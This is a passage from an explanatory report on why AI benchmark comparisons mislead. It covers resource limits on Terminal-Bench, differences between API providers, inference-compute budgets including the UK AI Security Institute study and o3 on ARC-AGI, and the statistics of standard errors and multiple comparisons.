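|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Errors fell by 3.7 percentage points as memory was raised to three times the recommended amount, but the score hardly changed. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was not close to a solution. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6. More than half of the later gain must therefore have come from something other than fewer crashes. Anthropic found that the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing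 large software packages or running demanding tests.

A resource limit can favour one model over another. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages. This works on a machine with enough memory, but under a tight limit they run out before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in functions, which needs much less memory.

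The experiment did not measure how often this changes which of two labs' models scores higher. Anthropic saw the same pattern in several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied, and it had not rigorously tested other companies' models. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of those problems ten times each, and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory.

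Anthropic concluded from these results that readers should doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the developers have documented their settings and the settings match. Moderate differences in resources changed the Terminal-Bench score by just under 2 points, and ordinary sampling error adds another 1 to 2. The 3-point threshold is a rough guide based mainly on one benchmark. It would be too low if one developer applied the strict limit and another had none, since that difference alone changed the score by 6 points.

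Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but it did not measure the effect. It suggested running agent tests at several times of day and on several days.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Anthropic recommended that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit for each task, and set the two close enough that the score is about the same at both. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount kept the score about the same and removed almost two thirds of the errors.

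To prepare Terminal-Bench 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose settings that would not affect the final scores. They also gave agents eight hours for every task. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time, although Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes does.

The generous settings make scores depend less on the evaluator's machines. They also make the benchmark a weaker test of efficiency, because an agent that uses heavy software scores as well as one that finds a lean solution.

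The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two had public solutions, two had unresolved technical or quality problems, and two had prompted models to refuse. Removing tasks that models refuse can help models with strict safety filters relative to others. The maintainers published the reason for each change, which matters because several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, help pay for the leaderboard's tests. The Anthropic engineer who devised the calibration method also ran the calibration for version 4.0.

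The new version numbers show which scores readers can compare. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means evaluators must run the models again. A change in the second means they only need to regrade existing answers, and a change in the third means old scores remain valid. Readers therefore cannot compare one model's Terminal-Bench 3.0 score with another's 4.0 score.

### How the evaluator reaches the model

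Outside evaluators usually send questions through an API, an online service that passes text to a model and returns its answer. Only the developer and its partners can run a closed model, but any company can host an open one, and some do it badly.

Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same. Every model's score depended on the provider. Some providers returned empty answers or cut answers off too early, and others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. Newer models had the most problems. For example, GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had more than the older Qwen3.

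Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if it still produced an error after three retries, which made the differences larger. For the results it publishes, Epoch normally tries to remove all such errors instead of counting them as wrong answers, but a less careful evaluator might not remove them.

The format of an evaluator's requests can also affect a model's score. Epoch AI cites MiniMax's report that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on τ-bench through the company's own API than through the standard format that most providers support. OpenAI has reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format. Both figures come from the developers, but they suggest that outside evaluators can underrate a model by using the most convenient connection.

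This problem affects some comparisons between countries more than others. Four of the five open models in Epoch AI's test came from Chinese developers. The developer's own API would be the safest reference, but it often has weaker data protection, so evaluators with confidential questions may avoid it. They may then rely on other providers just after a release, when bugs are most common and interest in the comparison is greatest.

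Even someone running a downloaded model on their own computer has to choose the software that runs it. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared five such programs in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, using three small models and six benchmarks. They first removed randomness by having each model always choose the most probable next token. Llama-3.2-1B's scores still shifted by an average of 0.055, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they replaced the reference program with Ollama. Gemma-3-1B's average shift was never more than 0.010.

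The differences generally grew when Masoudian and colleagues left each program on its default settings. By default, vLLM stops an answer after 16 tokens, while Ollama sets no limit. Evaluators can avoid this by using the same settings in every program, but some variation remains. The study tested three models with only about 1 billion to 1.5 billion weights each and included no programming or agent tasks, so the effect on leading models could be larger or smaller.

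Services that run closed models may also send some questions to a different model, as Anthropic's does when a request triggers Claude Fable 5's safety filter. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 on its index, Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the tasks, mostly on scientific questions. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions, but ordinary users probably ask fewer scientific questions.

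*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in Artificial Analysis' tests, the highest result at the time, although it refused 9% of the questions. If every refusal had counted as a wrong answer, its score would have been between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of those questions the backup model, Opus 4.8, got right. The 53% figure is the relevant one for a customer who uses the service with the backup model. But if Fable 5 alone is compared with a rival that scored 50%, which model ranks higher could depend on how refusals are counted.

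## How much computing each model was allowed

A model that solves half the problems on a hard benchmark may solve more of them if it can work for longer. Researchers use the term "inference compute" for the computing a model uses while answering. With more of it, a model can reason through more steps, check its work and recover from mistakes. A single score measures performance at only one level of inference compute, and a model that scores lower than a rival at that level may score higher at another.

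### Two curves that cross

Suppose an evaluator tests two invented models at four budgets:

| Token budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 42% |
| 1 million | 50% | 54% |
| 10 million | 55% | 66% |

On a chart where each step to the right multiplies the token budget by ten, A's line starts higher but climbs 5 points per step, while B's climbs 12 and crosses A's at about 270,000 tokens. A's developer could publish results at 100,000 tokens and B's developer at 1 million, and each would correctly report that its own model led under identical conditions. Real curves usually flatten once extra tokens stop helping.

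In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open models at seven limits on answer length, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Meta's Llama-3.3 70B came first at 256 tokens, with 62.4% against 48.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. At 1,024 tokens, gpt-oss came first with 92.3%, and the next best model scored 80.2%. Both leads were far too large to be due to chance. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, Llama led by 15.1 points at 1,024 tokens but trailed gpt-oss by 3.7 points at 4,096, a gap that was not statistically significant.

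Much of this comes from answers that hit the token limit before they were finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted an unfinished answer as wrong, and some models write far more than others before concluding. Even at 4,096 tokens, Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B failed to finish 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.3 70B. On the MATH-500 problems that all four models finished, Qwen-3 came first with 86.7%. Scores under tight limits therefore reflect brevity as well as mathematical ability. They are a fair measure for someone limited to short answers, but a poor guide to which model is better at mathematics.

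The same paper reports that models sometimes lost a correct answer when the limit rose, and attributes this to "overthinking". That explanation is doubtful because the models always output the most probable next token. Unless the prompt mentioned the limit, an answer that ended before the lower limit should have been the same under the higher one. Small variations in the service that hosted the models seem a more likely cause.

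The curves of leading models also cross. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) plotted scores on its general index against cost per task. Claude Opus 5 was among the best options for a buyer who wanted a high score, but its cheaper settings fell just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

### The AI Security Institute's study

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of how far larger token budgets raise scores. They tested three generations of Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six worked in the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run.

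When a run grew beyond 130,000 tokens of text, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers. A run ended early if a second model judged that the last few answers meant the same thing.

McFadyen and colleagues ran every task under two conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. In the other, it received a message saying whether the answer was correct, and the run stopped after a correct answer. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gives partial credit, so the model received its points instead. The main experiment had almost 24,000 runs, with five per task in each condition.

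The study then compared the scores at these large budgets with the scores at the budgets that evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
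| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The typical budgets for the two programming benchmarks are estimates, because their leaderboards limit time or the number of steps instead of tokens. Those budgets were already large, which helps explain the small gains. Broken tasks may also have limited the gains from extra computing on SWE-bench Pro. HealthBench scores hardly improved even with more than 600 times the usual budget, so testing with a small budget does not always understate a model's ability.

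The two large gains need careful interpretation. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half more problems solved, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but by 8.3 when they were not. Even without that feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct, much as pass@k does. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

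The study also drew on the institute's earlier cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find hidden text, with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving noticeably at the token limit. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, stopped improving early because it had reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the attack.

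### Why small budgets understate newer models

McFadyen and colleagues concluded that testing with a small, fixed token budget increasingly understates what the best models can do. As budgets grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving sooner, while later ones generally kept gaining. Newer models mostly used the extra tokens to solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably.

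The evidence that newer models gain more from a larger budget is stronger for some benchmarks than for others. The researchers calculated how quickly each model's score rose with its budget once the model had begun to solve tasks, and compared this rate with the model's release date. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if every newer model gained faster than every older one, was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.6 for both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. With only six models, a correlation of 0.6 or higher would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

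Newer models also tended to start succeeding at lower budgets on every benchmark. A test with a small computing budget will often identify the better model but make its lead look too small. This can distort comparisons between one lab's newest model and a rival's model from a year earlier. It can also make a lab's progress seem to slow down because the test has become too short.

The study does not show whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead. It covered only two developers and used one scaffold, which may have suited some models better than others. The researchers used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark and removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so the scores cannot be compared directly with published ones. The FrontierMath problems were public, and newer models may have been trained on them.

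### Four meanings of "the same budget"

An evaluator comparing two models can equalise the tokens, money or time each one uses, or its named effort setting, and this choice can change which model scores higher.

Suppose two invented models, A and B, cost $5 and $25 per million tokens. With 1 million tokens per task, B scores 54% and A scores 50%, but B costs $25 per task and A costs $5. With a budget of $5 per task, B is limited to 200,000 tokens and scores about 46%, below A's 50%. B scores higher than A only when each has a budget above about $21 per task.

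Real prices differ by much more. Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open Chinese model, at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A task that requires reading 100,000 tokens and writing 20,000 would cost $2 with Astra and about 2 cents with DeepSeek's model. Someone with $2 could try the task about 100 times with DeepSeek's model, which would be a large advantage if they can check which attempt worked.

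Two models with the same list price can produce very different bills. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), both models scored 53 on the general index at their "max" settings, but Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and cost $3.26, while Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 and cost $7.63. The written tokens cost about $1.35 and $3.90, and most of the rest came from what the models read. Agents reread earlier text at every step, and developers charge a reduced rate for rereading this stored text, which is $1 per million tokens with Astra and $0.25 with Fable 5.1.

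A model can also use the fewest tokens and still cost the most. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed 48 million tokens to complete an earlier version of the index, against 81 million for GPT-5.1 and 92 million for Gemini 3 Pro. Testing Claude cost $1,498, compared with $859 for GPT-5.1 and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The same number of tokens can represent different amounts of computing, because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way and a large model generally does more calculation per token than a small one. Scores also depend on how an evaluator divides the token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found an average score of 41.7% with one run of 5 million tokens, and 60.6% when they split the same total among ten shorter runs and counted any success. But on FrontierMath, the three newest models did better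 with one long run, so the choice between one run and ten can favour different models.

Comparing models at equal spending makes sense for a buyer, but prices can change when the model doesn't. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on the version of the index in use when the model launched. It would have cost about $5.16 if Anthropic had not cut the price of stored text. Prices also reflect profits, discounts and subsidies, so a low price doesn't show that a model uses little computing.

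Giving each model the same amount of time makes sense when someone is waiting for an answer. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55, but Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes per task and GPT-5.5 took 3.7. A five-minute limit would have interrupted Opus 4.8 more often. But a model's speed depends on the machines its company assigns to it and how many customers are using them, so results under a time limit partly reflect the company's equipment.

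Comparing models at the same effort setting doesn't ensure that they use the same amount of computing. Many developers use the same names for these settings, such as "low", "high" and "max", but each decides what its own settings mean. Between its low and max settings, Fable 5.1's output over the whole index rose from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and its score rose from 58 to 66. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 12 million tokens at "medium", slightly fewer than Fable 5.1 used at "low". At "max", Fable 5.1 wrote almost three times as many tokens per task as Astra.

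The same setting name can also mean different amounts of computing within one company. Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many tokens at "max" as its predecessor, Fable 5. McFadyen and colleagues ran the Claude models at "xhigh" and the OpenAI models at "high", and limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call. A table that lists two labs' models as "high" therefore does not show that they had similar budgets.

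### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The preview version of o3 that OpenAI presented in December 2024 is an early and extreme example of how much a budget can vary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two levels of computing, which OpenAI had asked it to test, on the same 100 private puzzles:

| Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
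| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one of these puzzles.

The cost estimates have changed several times, although the number of tokens used has not. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that ARC Prize first put the larger run at about $3,000 per task, and that by April 2025 its estimate was closer to $30,000. OpenAI had never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price. The current figure uses the later price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

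The choice of price could have decided whether o3 qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit. The smaller run cost $2,680 at the current price and qualified. At the price used for the April 2025 estimate, it would have cost more than $17,000.

Someone who compared the 87.5% with a rival's score at an ordinary budget would have attributed to o3 itself some of the gain that came from extra computing. The larger budget cannot explain the whole advance, though. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5% on the benchmark, about 70 points below o3's smaller run. ARC Prize argued that extra computing alone would not have brought GPT-4 to o3's level, but it did not publish GPT-4's scores at different computing budgets, which would test this.

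ARC Prize responded by requiring every reported result to include a measure of efficiency, starting with cost. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots score against cost per task and connects each model's results at different reasoning levels, so readers can partly see how the model's score changes with cost. ARC Prize's earlier comparison, *Which AI reasoning model is best*, found no single winner and recommended o3 for the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of accuracy and cost.

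### Identical conditions or each model's best

Evaluators who agree on how to measure the budget may still disagree about whether two models should have the same budget, scaffold, tools or prompts.

The argument for testing models under identical conditions is that any difference in scores must then come from the models or from chance. Identical conditions also prevent a developer from tuning the setup only for its own model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this approach for tracking progress, with matched computing budgets over a wide range.

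The case against a shared setup is that it can favor some models over others. A developer may train a model to use particular tools and to work for millions of tokens. In an unfamiliar scaffold with a small token budget, that model can fail at tasks it handles well in its own software, while a rival happens to suit the setup. Customers would normally use each model in a setup that suits it. *SciWorkBench* supports part of this argument, since neither of its two scaffolds was better for every model. McFadyen and colleagues accept the point and warn that a shared setup may not bring out everything a model can do.

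Testing each model at its best avoids that handicap but raises the problem of who does the tuning. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. Testers can always try more, so a "best" score is only the best found so far. If one team worked harder than the other, the gap between the scores partly reflects that extra effort.

A test that gives each of the invented models 100,000 tokens can show that A does better at that budget, but not that A is more capable in general. Testing each model at its best settings can show that B reaches 66% and A only 55%, but leaves open which is better for someone with a small budget. Testing both over the whole range of budgets would show which does better at each one, and whether one model leads at all of them.

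Some evaluators combine the two approaches. Artificial Analysis states that it tests all models under identical conditions. It uses the same questions and grading for every model, but it gives each reasoning model the longest output its developer allows. This reduces the number of unfinished answers, but the index therefore does not compare models at equal token limits.

Reporting both designs can settle a dispute when they give the same result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index. They also tied at 62 on its Coding Agent Index, where Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Astra cost about 40% as much as Fable 5.1 on the first index and 60% as much on the second. Anyone who objects that the general index handicapped one company's model would have to explain why the models also tied in the companies' own software.

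When the designs give different results, publishing both results at least shows where the difference comes from. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, was far higher in OpenAI's scaffold than in the standard one. People may still disagree about which score belongs in a headline. ARC Prize lists results from custom software separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, with the cost where available. One entry, an agent called Tycho, scored 100% on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $2,986.

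Readers can compare two results only if the publisher states the computing budget for each. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the benchmarks in their study, including developers' announcements, research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit and 57 did not state a cost limit.

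## Whether the gap is larger than the measurement error

Two equally capable models, tested the same way, will rarely get the same score. The questions may happen to cover topics that one model handles better, or the randomness in how models generate text may favor one of them. A gap between two scores is evidence of a difference in capability only if it is larger than chance would usually produce.

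Few publications give readers the figures to check whether a gap is larger than the measurement error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on draft guidance for benchmark testing. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST tells evaluators in the draft to report confidence intervals or standard errors instead of treating scores as absolute.

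### The standard error of a score

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its creators could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, treats them as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the score the model would get on the whole collection. If every answer is either right or wrong,

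standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that scores 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 points.

Both scores in a comparison contain some error. If testers measure the two models independently,

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. With 1.9 points for each, the result is 2.7 points. The usual 95% threshold is 1.96 times that, or 5.4 points. Equally good models would show a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, in about 5% of comparisons.

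The threshold depends heavily on the size of the benchmark. These figures are for two models that both score around 75%:

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one score | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 7.9 points | 21.9 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 3.1 points | 8.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

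GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified would have meant very little even if OpenAI had run all 500 problems.

The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. It almost doubled on MGSM, which has 2,500 questions but only 250 different mathematics problems, each in several languages.

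### Very small benchmarks

On a 30-question mathematics contest such as AIME 2024, one question is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics benchmarks, changing only the starting point for the models' random choices. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Scores were much more stable when averaged over at least ten runs.

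Some developers acknowledge the problem. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) calls accuracy comparisons based on a single run of AIME 2025 "questionable" and warns that even two sets of five runs can look different.

The usual formula is also unreliable on small tests. If a model answers 27 of 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a 95% interval of 79% to 101%. If it answers all 30 correctly, the standard error is zero, as though the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, gives 74% to 97% for the model with 27 correct answers and 89% to 100% for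 the one with 30.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested statistical methods for benchmarks of 15 to 100 questions. Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo found that the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the existing answers, usually gives intervals that are too narrow. For comparing two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method, while Arawjo found that an older, faster formula was more reliable in the worst cases. Either method corrects the width of the interval, but 30 questions are still too few to distinguish models that are a few points apart.

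### Testing both models on the same questions

The 5.4-point threshold does not account for two models usually taking the same test. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, so some of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores and cancels out of the gap.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions and get the same result on 450 of them. On the other 50, A alone is right 30 times and B alone 20 times. A leads by 10 questions, or 2 points, and

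standard error of the gap = √(30 + 20 − (30 − 20)² / 500) / 500 = 1.4 points

A's lead is still below the 95% threshold, which is now 2.8 points. That threshold is about half the one for independent tests, though, and neither developer had to write new questions to lower it.

Calculating the standard error of the gap between two models requires their results on each question, which vendor tables omit. If a table gives only the totals on a 500-question test, say 77% for A and 75% for B, the models may have disagreed on as few as 10 questions, all in A's favour, or on as many as 240, split 125 to 115. The standard error is 0.6 points in the first case, which makes the 2-point lead strong evidence that A is better, and 3.1 points in the second, which makes it almost no evidence.

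Readers who have only the total scores can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Wang, a researcher at Meta, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the gap between two models on the same questions is usually about the same as the standard error of a single score. At 75% on 500 questions, the threshold is then about 3.8 points. Two typical models would disagree on about 94 of the questions, so A and B in the example are more alike than most pairs.

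Miller invents a comparison of two models, Dreadnought and Galleon, in which the apparent winner changes after statistical analysis. Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and by 2.7 on MGSM. Galleon wins by 2.5 on MATH, which has 5,000 problems. Dreadnought seems better because it wins two of the three tests, and by larger margins. But only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant in a paired analysis that also accounts for the groups of related questions in MGSM.

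### Variation between runs

A model can also score differently when it takes the same test twice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified with three open models, two scaffolds and two levels of randomness. They ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of the 12 combinations, or 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

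The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two runs of an unchanged model would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Developers could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero did not remove the variation. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable next token, but rounding in the hardware and the way a service groups requests can change which token that is. In one programming task, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens before one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run later put its code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

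Lowering the temperature can also change the ability the test is meant to measure. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at a temperature of zero in the same scaffold.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median variation, detecting a 2-point improvement 80% of the time takes about nine runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The study included none of the leading closed models, which may vary less because chance affects a model's score less when it reliably solves most tasks. Scores on individual tasks can still vary widely. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same agent earned from 0% to 68% of the available points, although every run started from the same state.

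### Why repeated runs are not enough

Variation between runs and variation over questions are separate sources of error:

variance of the score = (variance over questions + variance between runs / K) / n

Here K is the number of runs and n is the number of questions. More runs reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more questions reduce both.

Wang illustrates the difference with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and both give the same answers every time. Repeating the test would always put B 2 points ahead, so error bars from the repeated runs would have zero width. But each score has a standard error of 5 points, and a different set of 100 questions could easily put A ahead. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for using error bars that reflect only the variation between runs.

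Repeated runs are still worthwhile because Wang found that they usually remove the larger of the two errors in paired comparisons. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's problems, an independent comparison needs a gap of 11 points. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and pairing them and averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller calculates the same effect for a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. With one run, the smallest gap that a comparison would detect 80% of the time is 12.9 points, and with ten runs it is 6.8. The paper gives 13.2 and 7.5 because of an arithmetic error. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 3,600 questions with one run each, or about 730 with enough runs to remove the variation between them.

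The relevant measurement error depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all similar questions. NIST tested 22 leading models and found pairs that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. The developer of the higher-scoring model in such a pair could correctly say that it did better on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it is better at graduate-level science.

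### Why more questions do not remove bias

If two developers used different prompts, tools or budgets, the gap in their table has three parts:

measured gap = true gap + effect of the different settings + random error

A larger benchmark reduces only the random error. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, but A's settings add 3 points to its score. With 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is 2.7 points and A's lead is not significant. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the lead becomes significant, so readers are more confident in the wrong conclusion that A is better.

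Li and Ni compared real models on ARC-Easy and found that the winner depended on whether the prompt included solved examples. They used 2,365 questions, and the lead in each setting stayed significant after they corrected for every comparison on the benchmark. A reader who saw only one of the two results could not have learned of the reversal from its error bars. Error bars also would not show the 6 points that Anthropic gained on Terminal-Bench by removing the memory limit.

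A biased grader causes the same problem. Arawjo simulated language models that graded answers on a five-point scale with various biases. For several common measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the grader's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent grader adds little random error, so even a small bias in favour of one model looks significant. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of the answers and using their grades to correct the comparison.

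### A table with twenty rows

Suppose a table compares two equally good models on 20 unrelated benchmarks. Each row has a 5% chance of showing a significant gap, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Each developer has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant lead for its own model.

The largest lead can look impressive even when it is entirely due to chance. If every benchmark has 500 questions, the models score around 75% and the tests are independent, the developer's best row will show a lead of about 5 points on average. The same effect occurs when a developer tests many variants on Arena and publishes the best one. A table of five models is even more likely to contain such leads, because each row has ten pairs to compare.

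The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 rows, the gap needed in any one row rises from 5.4 points to 8.3. Arawjo considers this too strict when the comparisons are strongly correlated, as they often are when models answer the same questions, and recommends methods that account for the correlation. A reader who chose one benchmark before seeing the results doesn't need a correction, but a headline about the most favourable of 20 rows does.

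### Overlapping intervals and small leads

Readers who know about error bars can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real lead because the bars overlap. Suppose two models score 75% and 81% on separate sets of 500 questions. Their 95% intervals, 71.2% to 78.8% and 77.6% to 84.4%, overlap. But the 6-point gap has a standard error of 2.6 points, and equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

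Overlapping error bars are misleading because the true scores would be equal only if one model had been lucky and the other unlucky. Arawjo writes that reading overlapping error bars by eye "does not answer the question" of which model is best, and recommends an interval for the difference itself. When both models answered the same questions, separate intervals are even less informative because they don't account for the luck that the models share.

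Two models may still differ when the gap between their scores fails the test. In the paired example, where A led by 2 points, the 95% interval ran from B leading by 0.8 points to A leading by 4.8. The data fit a 4-point lead for A as well as they fit a tie. To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator would have to choose the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

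Several small leads can add up to good evidence. If model A led by 2 points on five separate benchmarks, each with a standard error of 1.4, its average lead would still be 2 points, but the standard error would fall to 1.4 / √5, or 0.6. The average lead would be significant even though none of the five leads was. Counting wins can also be informative. If two models were equally good, one of them would win at least 16 of 20 independent benchmarks only about 1% of the time.

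Both calculations assume that nobody chose the rows for their results and that each row adds new information. Five coding benchmarks, for example, may largely repeat one another. The settings also have to match, because a difference can push every row in the same direction. If a developer gave its own model a larger token budget in all 20 tests, 16 wins might show only that the larger budget helped.

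## Turning scores into a lead between countries or labs

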